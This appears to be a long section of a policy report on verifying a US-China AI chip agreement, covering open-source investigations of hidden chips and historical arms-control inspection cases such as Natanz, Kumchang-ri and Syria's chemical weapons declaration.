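Chinese officials have said little about the substance of American accusations about chips. They neither confirmed nor denied that DeepSeek held banned Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia, and they rejected the espionage allegations about Nvidia without going into detail.

China's statements about other subjects give a better idea of how it might answer. In July 2024 a foreign ministry spokesperson said that Washington had never offered "substantial evidence" that China was giving military support to Russia (Xinhua's *China slams U.S. for spreading disinformation*, 2024). A year later another spokesperson said that American intelligence agencies and cybersecurity companies had framed China over hacking to get more money from Congress (Global Times, 2025).

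American officials can dismiss Chinese denials just as easily. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Security and Foreign Affairs Year in Review* (2025) says that Beijing often uses outright denials to try to mask malicious activities. If Chinese officials expect Washington to accuse them whether or not they have hidden anything, and American officials expect Beijing to deny everything, neither accusations nor denials will much change anyone's estimate of whether the declaration is complete.

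In October 2025, China accused the United States of attacking its national time-keeping system with dozens of cyber weapons (Associated Press, *China says the U.S. used dozens of 'special cyberattack weapons'*, 2025). Under a chip agreement, China might similarly report an undeclared cluster on an American military base. American officials would then want to see the evidence, suspect that China was trying to get inspectors onto the base, and wonder who had leaked the information.

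Each government would be both accuser and accused, which should moderate what it demands. If China insisted that accusers reveal their sources, it would have to reveal its own, and if the United States wanted inspections on short notice, it would have to open its own bases. Selective reporting would also matter less between the two, since each has good reason to report on the other. It would remain a problem for everyone else, because either could ignore a friendly country's hidden chips, or the two could quietly agree not to expose each other's.

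Neither country could be an impartial judge. The draft treaty's council would at first consist of only these two countries, so if a finding needed both votes, each could block a finding against itself. In practice, each would rely on its own intelligence to decide whether to stay in the agreement. If other countries joined the council, the accuser could try to persuade them, and they would need access to the evidence.

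China's conduct in the test-ban talks suggests what it might ask for. At the start, it disagreed with the United States about using national technical means (Medeiros 2001). In the later stages, it withheld agreement because of concerns that inspections could be abused, according to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*. Its chief negotiator, Sha Zukang, had represented China at the search of the Yinhe. That experience may have influenced him, though public accounts don't prove it.

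The final treaty of 1996 requires 30 of 51 council members to approve an inspection. A request may use information from national technical means, but only "technical information" obtained in line with international law, so an informant's report alone is not enough. A similar rule for chips would hardly hinder the search for large clusters, but it would exclude the human sources needed to find small ones.

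China's attitude to an inspecting body can change, however. In *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang*, Sha told Heilmann (2016) that China at first regarded the IAEA as a watchdog for the interests of developed countries. China joined in 1984, and by 1995 its attitude was "quite favourable", partly because the agency had helped China's nuclear industry meet technical standards. A chip body that also offered members something useful, such as help securing data centres, might win trust in the same way.

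Fear of spying may be harder to overcome, because it can grow as verification improves. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a US-Chinese agreement to declare and monitor large training runs. Monitors might check compliance using data on power use, network traffic and how busy the chips are. The same data could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Better AI analysis would help monitors catch violations, but it would also let them extract more secrets, including from data collected years earlier.

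Daley describes how fear of exposure can reinforce itself. A government that fears exposure restricts the data it provides. The other side then doubts its compliance more, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear.

A baseline declaration is less likely to start this loop than the agreement Daley considers, because it lists chips and their locations, not what the chips compute. But checking whether the list is complete can still start it. If inspectors suspected that a declared site held more chips than the owner admitted, they might ask for a month of electricity records, which could also reveal when the owner was training a model.

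Daley mainly proposes that the inspected side should be able to verify what monitors collected, kept and passed on. In the electricity example, a meter that both governments had examined could report only whether the site's peak load was consistent with the declared number of chips, and the owner would keep the detailed readings. This would limit what the inspectors learn but, as Daley acknowledges, not what national intelligence services infer from other sources.

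## Independent analysts as challengers of a declaration

Open-source analysts are researchers outside government who work from public records, commercial satellite images and trade data. China can dismiss an American intelligence report because nobody outside the American government can see the evidence behind it, but a loan record from China's own central bank, the kind of evidence these analysts look for, is harder to dismiss. Before they turned to chips, the analysts spent two decades testing claims about hidden weapons, with some notable successes and some bad mistakes.

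### Evidence that anyone can check

An open-source investigation usually starts with a record that someone made for another purpose, such as a university's invitation to bid on a server contract, a lender's registration of collateral, or a customs office's shipment log that a data company sells. The analyst compares the record with evidence from other sources, such as a satellite image of the delivery address, and publishes the documents, the coordinates and the reasoning.

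A government that distrusts the analyst can look up the same record or buy its own image. In the earlier example, a reader who expected the accuser to invent a report one time in five could never give that report a likelihood ratio above 5, however good the spying. That limit does not apply to evidence the reader has checked. The reader may still think the analyst has misunderstood the record, but both can examine it when they argue about what it means.

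Publication also brings in people who know things the analyst doesn't. The forged Niger documents passed through several intelligence services before the IAEA exposed them. Anyone familiar with Niger's government could have spotted the wrong job titles, but few such people had the chance to look.

### Natanz and Lavizan-3

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the political arm of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, announced in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. It described Natanz as a nuclear fuel plant. In December David Albright and Corey Hinderstein of the Institute for Science and International Security published commercial satellite images of Natanz and identified it as a centrifuge plant for enriching uranium, which was more alarming because centrifuges can also make material for a bomb. Mohamed ElBaradei confirmed their identification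 in February 2003, when he visited Natanz and saw centrifuges there.

The exiles credited their own network inside Iran. But in 2006 the *New Yorker* reported that an adviser to Reza Pahlavi, the son of Iran's last shah, said the information came from a friendly government, which had offered it to more than one opposition group. Many people assume he meant Israel, though nobody has proved it. American intelligence had reportedly been watching Natanz already.

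If a government did supply the tip, it chose which country's secrets to expose. But it could not have made up the buildings, and once Albright and Hinderstein had published the images, it hardly mattered whether the exiles were honest.

Natanz was also not yet a clear breach of Iran's duty to declare. Under the rules Iran then followed, it did not have to describe a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. An analyst who finds a half-built data centre would face a similar problem, because a baseline declaration covers chips and the hall would still be empty.

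The same exiles made another announcement in February 2015, while Iran was negotiating its nuclear deal. They said Iran was enriching uranium with advanced centrifuges in underground halls at a site on the edge of Tehran, which they called Lavizan-3. As evidence, they showed a photograph of a heavy door that supposedly blocked radiation.

Within days, people on the internet traced the photograph to the website of an Iranian company that sells safes. Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and his colleagues found that the facility appeared to belong to Matiran, a company that makes identity cards and other secure documents, which would explain the guards and locked rooms. They also found no signs in old satellite images of the digging that large underground halls would have required.

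No inspector is known to have visited the site, so the refutation depends on the photograph, the company's records and the images. It is still convincing, because the exiles' main physical evidence was the door, and their picture of it came from a sales catalogue. Anyone who trusted the exiles because they had been right about Natanz would have been misled. A group can be right about one site because somebody gave it good information, and lack equally good information about the next.

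### Silos in the desert and warheads in tunnels

In June 2021 Decker Eveleth, a researcher working with Lewis, searched commercial satellite images of China's northern deserts for missile silos. He looked for inflatable domes like those China had put over the silos it was building at a known training site. Near Yumen, in Gansu province, he found about 120 construction sites spaced a few kilometres apart, many under similar domes. At the time China had only about 20 silos for its older long-range missiles.

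About four weeks later, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported around 110 more sites near Hami, in Xinjiang. A researcher at the US Air Force's Air University then found a third field, in Inner Mongolia. Some Chinese commentators suggested that the Yumen site was a wind farm, but wind turbines do not need domes over their foundations. The Pentagon described all three fields in its annual report that November, and two years later it counted at least 300 silos.

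The Pentagon's agreement would not persuade a reader who distrusts the Pentagon, but that reader could buy images of Yumen and count the silos. Images could not show how many silos would receive a missile, and the analysts noted that China might leave many of them empty. Work at Yumen had also been under way for more than a year before anyone outside government reported it, whereas a state could fill a warehouse with chips in a few weeks.

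Guessing at a structure's contents from its size can produce an estimate far above others, as in a 2011 study of China's tunnels. Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official who taught at Georgetown University, spent three years with his students collecting Chinese television footage, military journals and blog posts about the tunnels of China's missile force. Chinese media had put their length at about 5,000 kilometres. Karber suggested that such a network might hide as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, while most outside estimates were in the low hundreds.

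Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists traced the figure of 3,000 through Chinese blogs to a single essay posted to an internet discussion group in 1995. The blogs were therefore a case of circular reporting, which he could show because every source along the way was public.

Other critics compared the figure of 3,000 warheads with China's supply of plutonium. At 4 kilograms each, that many warheads would have needed 12 tonnes, but outside estimates gave China roughly two tonnes for weapons. In 2020 the Pentagon still put China's stockpile in the low 200s of warheads.

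The tunnels were real, and Karber's students had found a good deal of material that few Western analysts had read. But a long tunnel may contain few warheads or none. Someone who estimates hidden chips from a building's floor area or power supply could make the same mistake, and could correct it in the same way, by comparing the estimate with the number of chips that factories have made.

### What Chinese tenders and Asian trade data contain

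Open-source analysts can also look for banned chips without satellite images. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that investigates illicit trade, combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It identified three ways restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users.

Some universities and research institutes buy restricted chips directly. Between July 2025 and January 2026 they bought at least 56 for $1.7 million, as part of larger contracts worth millions of dollars. The sellers were companies without the usual credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry.

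C4ADS found 50 shipments of chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

The remaining pathway is opaque corporate ownership. C4ADS focused on Megaspeed, the Singapore company in the December indictment, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS says Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. This is much weaker than the evidence about the universities because it concerns who owns the importer, not where the chips went.

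At the universities' average price of about $30,000 per chip, the diverted shipments would have contained about 440 chips. Adding the 56 brings the total to about 500, less than 0.1% of the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's central smuggling estimate. C4ADS warns that its findings "almost certainly understate" the trade, because it counted only chips named in a document and searched only six months of government records. This is very likely right, but the size of the undercount cannot be determined from those records.

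A study like this would therefore be of little use for checking China's declared total, but more useful for checking particular owners. If a university had bought 24 restricted chips in an open tender and did not appear in the register, a verification body could ask about the omission without relying on any government's secrets. But many such purchases would fall below the declaration threshold.

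*Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) describes a larger search of the same kind, in which Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese tenders, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures involving restricted Nvidia chips, together worth over $3.2 billion. The total includes planned as well as finished projects, so it overstates what had been installed. American intelligence apparently made a similar mistake about the cargo of the Yinhe.

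### A catalogue of large data centres

Epoch AI lists data centers. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, it finds candidates in public sources and earlier research, and confirms the details from permits, company documents and satellite images. The cooling equipment visible in the images gives a rough idea of how much power a site can use. Epoch AI publishes the results, so readers can dispute an entry.

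The catalogue covers facilities that house about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 15%. The public knows which companies own most of the rest, but the catalogue does not list the buildings that house them. The share is low partly because Epoch AI looked only for sites large and visible enough to verify, so a more thorough search would find more.

Independent analysts are likely to have the poorest coverage of the places where a challenger would most need it. American developers have to file permits that anyone can read, while Chinese filings are harder to get. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that an earlier worldwide count of large data centres probably missed some in China. Outsiders would therefore be more likely to notice if the United States left a large commercial site off its declaration than if China did. Neither country publishes permits for data centres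 on its military bases.

A catalogue sets a minimum for an honest declaration, because every other party could immediately see if a state left out a listed site. But a state that means to cheat can also read the catalogue, and would declare everything in it.

### Blackwell chips on a network and in a loan file

In October and November 2026, journalists and a security company found banned Blackwell chips in China by reading records that their owners had left unsecured. None of the finds was large, but China was not supposed to have any of these chips.

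Liu reports in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that the Israeli security company Lava detected 32 Nvidia B300 chips on a network belonging to state-owned China Telecom. Lava found them through monitoring software that operators use to track their chips' temperature and workload. HardverFokusz.hu's *Tiltott Nvidia chipeket találtak Kínában* (2026) adds that the software was an Nvidia tool whose data anyone could read without a password.

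This is unusually direct evidence, because the chips' own output showed that they were switched on. But Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* notes that Lava could not tell where they were. A telecommunications company also carries other companies' traffic, so the chips may have belonged to a customer. The finding is also hard to repeat, because the operator can prevent it by setting a password. Nvidia replied that chip smuggling was "a drop in the bucket", which plays down the size of the trade but does not dispute that these chips were on the network.

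A month later Bloomberg reported on the Shanghai data centre where the company Shuoyao had pledged a GB300 rack as collateral for a loan. The rack's serial number was in documents sent to Chinese regulators that month, according to the report as carried by The Business Times. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had once said that such racks were too big to smuggle. A standard one holds 72 Blackwell chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms.

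Stan explains that Bloomberg's reporters entered the serial number in a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack. Gigabyte at first declined to say who had bought it. Three days later, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026), Gigabyte said it had matched the numbers to shipments it made to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. It did not name the customer and did not know how the equipment had got to Shanghai, but it promised to stop deliveries if the customer had broken their agreement.

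An intelligence service would have struggled to get that answer from the manufacturer. Bloomberg had published its evidence, so the manufacturer could check it against company files, and the company's share price gave it a reason to reply quickly. The loan papers, warranty database and shipping records came from separate organisations and were consistent with each other.

They do not quite prove that the rack is in Shanghai. A borrower pledging equipment he did not have could copy a genuine serial number from a photograph, and it would still match Gigabyte's records. The lender had money at stake and probably looked at the rack, but no outsider is known to have done so. As in the Supermicro case, an inspector would want to read the number from the working hardware.

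A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, had listed a GB200 server and 32 servers with older H200 chips at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan from a leasing company. A Shanghai government agency owns the lender, so part of the local government could have known about the chips. Reuters separately found central bank records of up to $270 million worth of AI equipment that companies linked to Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed, had used to raise money. Much of it was listed at this data centre. The full $270 million would buy about 7,700 chips in eight-chip servers at the roughly $280,000 per server that Lui's customers paid, though the records may include other equipment.

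Shuoyao said its ties to Megaspeed were "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Megaspeed denied wrongdoing and said Alice Huang had left in August 2025. Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026) points out that Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed itself had sent the hardware there.

Nvidia had been more confident a few weeks earlier. On 29 October Jensen Huang said the company had studied Megaspeed's chips and "counted every one" (*Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal*, 2026). Nvidia also said it had stopped supplying Megaspeed in 2025. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg then found Megaspeed had kept importing Nvidia hardware after that date. These imports make it harder to believe that Nvidia counted every chip, though they don't show that any chips went to China.

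Some documents are harder to verify than the loan papers. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a deal under which the Chinese developer would rent 32 servers. Moonshot disputes the documents. There is no warranty database for checking a contract between two private companies, so readers have to decide whether to believe Bloomberg or Moonshot.

| Finding | Number of chips | What the evidence shows about them |
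|---|---|---|
| C4ADS, universities | 56 | Bought |
| C4ADS, shipments | About 440, estimated from their value | Shipped to Hong Kong or China |
| Lava, China Telecom's network | 32 | Switched on, at an unknown address |
| Bloomberg, Shuoyao's rack | 72 | Pledged for a loan, at a known address |
| Bloomberg, Kezhan's H200 servers | About 256, at eight per server | Listed for a loan, at a known address |
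| Bloomberg, Moonshot's servers | About 256, at eight per server | Rented, if the disputed documents are genuine |

Satellites would have missed every one of these groups, since even 256 Blackwells equal only about 550 H100s. Paper records can therefore reveal clusters far too small to see from above, as long as the owner has to borrow, advertise or insure. But a government that pays cash for chips and puts them on a military base leaves no such records.

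### How independent the analysts are

The organisations behind most of these findings are American, and Lava is Israeli. A Chinese official could reasonably ask who pays them and what they want. C4ADS recommends stronger enforcement of American export controls. The researcher who found the third silo field worked for the US Air Force. In January 2025, Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open about OpenAI's funding of a mathematics test Epoch AI had developed. OpenAI had already used the test to advertise a model.

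Money and nationality affect which countries an organisation investigates, even though they don't make a serial number false. A challenger whose reports are all true but all about China can mislead, as can a government that reports in the same way. China already objects to analysts' funding. Its foreign ministry has repeatedly dismissed the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's research on detention camps in Xinjiang because the institute takes money from the American government, although much of that research consists of satellite images that anyone can buy.

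Many of the sharpest commercial satellite images come from American companies, which need a government licence. From 1997 an American law kept these companies from selling detailed images of Israel, and the resolution limit stayed at two metres until 2020. In March 2025 the American government suspended Ukraine's access to a government service that supplied commercial images. An American administration could similarly make it harder for analysts to look at an ally's data centres.

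Governments can also publish secret information through analysts without admitting that it came from them, as one may have done with Natanz. This can protect a source, but it can also lead to circular reporting, for example if an American official accuses a company and has also told an independent institute where to look. The image the institute publishes is still new evidence about the building, but its decision to examine that building is not, because it followed the official's tip.

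Analysts can lose a public source by using it, just as intelligence services can lose a secret one. In 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that China had restricted foreigners' access to several databases of companies, tenders and academic papers, partly because American think tanks had used them to write about China's military and technology. Borrowers in Shanghai now have a reason to leave serial numbers out of their loan files. Open-source analysts rarely weigh this risk as an intelligence service would, because their purpose is to publish.

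People inside China bear the greatest risk. In March 2023 the police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American company that does background research on businesses, and detained five Chinese employees, who spent two years in custody. That July a revised law extended the definition of espionage to documents and data that concern national security, without specifying exactly which ones. An analyst in Washington can safely download a tender, but a student in Shanghai who photographs the loading dock to confirm it might go to prison. The draft treaty protects people who report violations, but not people who help a foreign newspaper. Analysts therefore often cannot get the site visit that would settle a question.

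Forged satellite images are a growing problem, but so far analysts have had a good defence, which is to compare them with images from other sources. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in July 2014, Russia's defence ministry published satellite images that supposedly showed Ukrainian missile launchers that day. The investigative group Bellingcat compared them with commercial images and found that the vegetation did not match the date. In 2021 researchers at the University of Washington showed that AI could make a real neighbourhood look like part of another city in a satellite image. Such an image can look perfect, but the forger cannot change the pictures that other companies' satellites took of the same place that week. Loan papers and contracts are easier to forge because often only one copy exists.

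### Making the findings harder to dismiss

Analysts could start by saving evidence in a way that others can confirm. If only the analyst has saved a copy of a loan record, China can delete the original and call the copy a fake. A published hash would prove that nobody altered the copy after the hash was published, but not that the copy was genuine. It would be better to ask two universities in other countries to download the same record before the report comes out.

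Teams with members from several countries would partly answer the complaint about nationality. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, whose members come from countries including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, has published estimates of the world's plutonium and enriched uranium since 2006. A similar panel for chips could buy images of every large country on the same schedule and publish what it found in each. Its Chinese and Russian members would have less freedom to publish unwelcome results about their own governments, so the panel might need a rule that no members work on their own country.

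Analysts should also say when somebody tipped them off, even if they cannot name the person. A government that uses analysts to shield its own source will dislike this, because the suspected country would know there is a source to look for. The analyst could instead tell only the verification body, which could then avoid counting the same information twice.

The most useful reform may be a public record of mistakes. Intelligence services rarely know how often they raise false alarms, and would not publish the figure if they did. Open-source analysts could measure theirs. Suppose they examined 200 buildings and published a list of 40 they thought contained AI chips, and inspectors then visited all 200. If 30 of the 40 had chips, along with 10 of the other 160, the analysts would have found 75% of the buildings with chips and raised a false alarm at about 6% of those without. Readers could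 then give the analysts' next report a likelihood ratio of about 12, and China could check that figure as easily as the United States could. However, the figure would apply only to buildings like those in the test, and analysts would probably do worse against an owner who was trying to hide chips.

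## When a suspicion justifies an inspection

Even an analyst with a good record can only say that a building probably contains AI chips, so somebody has to go inside to find out. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes methods that a state can use on its own, such as satellite images and tips from insiders, from inspections, which need the suspected state's approval. In arms control treaties, states give that approval in advance by agreeing on the conditions under which they will let inspectors in. The treaties differ widely in how much evidence they require and in who decides whether an inspection goes ahead.

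### How much suspicion is enough

No arms control treaty gives the required level of suspicion as a percentage, but simple arithmetic shows what it depends on. Let p be the chance that inspectors will find a hidden cluster, B the benefit of finding one, and C the harm from a visit that finds nothing, such as exposed secrets and worse relations. An inspection is worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

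which is the same as p > C / (B + C). If finding a cluster is worth ten times the harm of a fruitless visit, a 9% chance is enough. If it is worth only three times as much, the chance has to be above 25%.

In the earlier example, a single report raised the chance to 34% for a reader who trusted the accuser and to 13% for one who suspected it was made up. With a threshold of 9%, both would send inspectors, but with a threshold of 25%, only the first would. A state with a military base to protect will also set C much higher than its accuser does, so two governments can disagree about the inspection even when they agree on the evidence.

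### What the treaties require

The table compares existing rules with the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, and the CFE Treaty of 1990 limited tanks, artillery and other conventional weapons in Europe.

| Inspection | Evidence needed | Does national intelligence count? | Who decides | Use so far |
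|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA special inspection | The agency considers the state's information inadequate | Yes, in practice since the early 1990s | The agency asks and the state must agree; a majority of board members voting can call access "essential and urgent" | Romania in 1992, at its own request; North Korea refused in 1993 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | A concern about a violation, with the information behind it | Yes | It goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council object within 12 hours | None known since 1997 |
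| Nuclear test ban treaty, on-site inspection | Technical signs of a nuclear explosion | Only technical information | At least 30 of 51 council members must approve | None; the treaty is not in force |
| INF Treaty, quota inspection | None | No reason needed | The inspecting state chooses a declared site | Hundreds |
| CFE Treaty, quota inspection | None | No reason needed | The inspecting state chooses; the host may refuse visits outside declared sites | Thousands |
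| Draft AI treaty, challenge inspection | "Credible information" | Yes | Every member of the council must agree | None; only a proposal |

The voting rules determine how much support an accused state needs to stop an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state would have to persuade 31 council members to object, and neither it nor the accuser may vote. Under the test ban treaty, 22 members could stop an inspection by not voting for it. Under the draft AI treaty, an accused state that sits on the council could stop an inspection with its own vote alone.

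No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the United States has publicly accused several members of breaking it. An accuser might find nothing, reveal a source, or face a retaliatory request. The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under the New START treaty, which gave each side an annual quota, before the pandemic stopped them in 2020. States seem much more willing to inspect when they don't have to accuse anyone. But nearly all quota inspections go to declared sites, where the host expects visitors, so this record is only a rough guide to how states would behave when a suspected site is undeclared.

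### One vote can stop an inspection

Under the draft AI treaty, any party can request a challenge inspection if it has credible information about dangerous AI activities, which include keeping undeclared chips. The draft does not define "credible".

Once the council approves, the suspected country has 24 hours to let inspectors in. During that time, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused must accept the inspectors, who may report only information relevant to the agreement. No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

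Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. The convention lets an inspection go ahead unless a large majority objects, while their draft allows one only by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and no clause keeps a member from voting on its own case, so China could block a US request for an inspection in China. Either country could also block an inspection of a friendly third country. Barring the accuser and the accused from voting would not solve the problem, because nobody would be left to decide a dispute between the two founding members.

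Scher and colleagues have several reasons for giving the United States and China this power. They think no agreement would be viable without both countries, and that powerful states will join only if the terms suit their security interests. A small council can also make decisions faster. And both countries would continue to use their own intelligence services to verify compliance, so inspections would not be the only check.

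The draft also allows what it calls protective actions. A party with credible evidence that another state is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty may, as a last resort, sabotage or attack that state's AI hardware. The party does not need the council's approval first, though the council reviews the action afterwards. Blocking an inspection could therefore be dangerous, and a state with nothing to hide would have a strong reason to let inspectors in.

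This argument has some merit, but it depends on a threat that may not be believable. Few governments would bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country over a 34% suspicion, and a government that did would have skipped the inspection that could have shown it was wrong. The veto is also hard to reconcile with the view of Scher and colleagues that challenge inspections are critical because, without a real risk of detection, each side may fear that the other is cheating.

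A better compromise might let the United States and China each inspect sites in the other country up to ten times a year without a council vote. The annual limit would already prevent endless harassment, and the council could still vote on all other requests.

### Visits that need no reason

The INF Treaty worked much like this at declared sites. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five. The inspecting side picked a site from the agreed list and did not have to explain its choice.

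Under the CFE Treaty, a state could use part of its inspection quota to inspect an area of up to 65 square kilometres that contained no declared site. The host could refuse, but then had to provide reasonable assurance by other means that the area held no weapons covered by the treaty.

A quota of inspections protects sources because the inspecting state makes no accusation. The state does not have to give the verification body a report that could identify a source, such as an electrician, or persuade a council that the source is reliable. The owner of a hidden cluster may still suspect a tip when inspectors arrive, but has no written accusation to search for clues about who gave it.

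The host pays for this protection by admitting foreigners who may have no good reason to be there, and who could use the visit to spy. The inspecting state also has to decide where to use a limited number of visits. Suppose it uses all 20 at sites of the kind in the example:

| Chance of a cluster at each site | Clusters found on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 34%, after a report from a trusted service | 6.8 | 0.02% |
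| 13%, after a report that may be invented | 2.6 | 6% |
| 5%, with no report | 1 | 36% |

The inspectors would find about seven clusters in the first case and two or three in the second. These figures assume that the sites are independent and that the chips are still there when the inspectors arrive. If the state protected its sources by making ten of its visits to sites without a report, to disguise the other ten, it would find about four clusters instead of seven.

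A quota of 20 can be enough when the intelligence is good. In a country with ten clusters among 200 suitable buildings, the service in the example would report about 17 buildings. Inspectors could visit all of them and find six clusters, but would miss the four that the service had not reported.

The same quota would be far too small for a search without tips. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* estimates that a search for small hidden clusters in the United States would in many scenarios require about 30,000 inspections a year, roughly as many as the American workplace safety agency carries out. Domestic inspectors would have to do nearly all of them, and a rival country would have to trust those inspectors.

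Electricity meters could provide a reason for an inspection without endangering anyone. AI chips tend to run day and night, so their electricity demand is steadier than that of most businesses, which close in the evening. Among 796 metered buildings that used more than 50 kilowatts on average, only six had such steady demand. If the same share applied to the roughly 492,000 American commercial buildings that use that much power, about 3,700 would have similarly steady demand. An estimate from a model of the national building stock puts the number below ten.

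The accused state could check such evidence itself, but it would first have to share its meter data, and a cluster behind a large factory's meter could still go unnoticed.

### Empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence had found a huge underground complex in North Korea, about 40 kilometres from Yongbyon. Satellite images showed thousands of people working at the site, Kumchang-ri. Some American officials feared that North Korea was building a reactor or a reprocessing plant there, which would violate the 1994 Agreed Framework.

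North Korea denied it and at first demanded $300 million for a visit. In March 1999 it agreed to admit an American team, and the United States agreed to support a potato-growing project. Washington also sent a large amount of food aid, which it said was unrelated.

The team visited the site that May. The State Department announced in June that it was a large, unfinished and empty tunnel complex, with no reactor or reprocessing plant. On a second visit a year later, the Americans found no important change. They never publicly established what the tunnels were for.

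North Korea could have removed equipment in the nine months between the newspaper report and the first visit, but it could not easily have changed the shape of the tunnels. The State Department judged that their layout was unsuitable for a plutonium-producing reactor, and this was much stronger evidence than the empty rooms. The site could still have held a reprocessing plant after major changes.

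The visit also did not rule out secret nuclear work elsewhere in the country. North Korea was probably already acquiring uranium enrichment equipment from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and in 2010 it showed visiting Americans an enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

The inspection was still useful. Members of Congress had threatened to cut off money for the Agreed Framework over the tunnels, and the visits removed that objection. A visit that finds nothing can therefore have benefits as well as drawbacks, so less suspicion is needed to justify it.

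### Syria's declaration, 2013 to 2026

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after the nerve gas attack near Damascus. It joined under pressure from Russia and the United States, to avoid American airstrikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. It then declared its chemical weapons to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance with the convention.

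According to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a monthly report from May, all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014 have been destroyed, and inspectors have verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. But since 2014 the organisation has raised 26 issues about what Syria left out of its declaration, and by May 2026 it had resolved only seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions.

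Under a special decision of September 2013, any member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons could name a site that it believed had been part of Syria's chemical weapons programme. Inspectors would then visit unless the organisation's director-general considered it unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. Syria could not block a visit by winning a vote. Even so, members' suspicions did not produce a complete declaration, because inspectors still needed to know where to look and needed honest answers from the government.

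That changed after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities let inspectors interview former weapons experts and gave them dozens of boxes of documents. The OPCW now has information that more than 100 locations may have been involved, in addition to the 26 Syria declared. It does not say in the report where this information came from, so the role of foreign intelligence is unclear.

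By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and concluded that Syria might have had to declare at least four of them. If about one in five of the 100 suspected sites turned out the same way, Syria would have left out about 20. This estimate is rough because the inspectors did not choose which sites to visit at random. Still, a declaration can be incomplete even if most of the suspected sites did not need to be declared.

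The clearest evidence came that month, when a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 attack, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) reports that by September Syria had found another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents, and had declared two storage sites. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under their supervision since 2014.

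The Syrian state news agency reported that inspectors identified more suspected chemical weapons equipment in early November (Ibrahim (2026), *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). On 26 November the agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile (Shatta (2026), *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

The 42 bombs and the undeclared production facility prove that the 2013 declaration was far from complete, although the bombs were unfilled and so do not show that Assad had kept a large arsenal ready for use. Confirming the suspicions took more than twelve years and a change of government. That would be too slow for a chip agreement, because a large hidden cluster could reach the draft treaty's training limit within days.

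Even a cooperative government can lose track of things that are easy to move. In early 2026 the Syrian army began investigating the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo that the authorities had reported to inspectors. Buried chemicals were easier to investigate. Samples from decaying barrels still contained a chemical warfare agent.

### When a state refuses, or the hall is empty

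If a state has a duty to admit inspectors, refusing them can itself be a violation, as it was for North Korea in 1993. Under the draft AI treaty, that duty begins only when the council approves an inspection. A council member that vetoes the request can therefore keep inspectors out without breaking the agreement.

A state's refusal of an inspection may still be evidence of a hidden cluster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would refuse 70% of the time if it had something large and immovable to hide, and 20% of the time if it only wanted to protect other secrets. The likelihood ratio is 3.5, so a refusal raises the chance of a hidden cluster from 34% to 65%.

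But a state that can move its chips has less need to refuse. It can spend a few days discussing the inspectors' names, empty the hall and then invite the inspectors in. If this meant that guilty states refused only 30% of the time, the ratio would fall to 1.5, and a refusal would raise the chance to only 44%.

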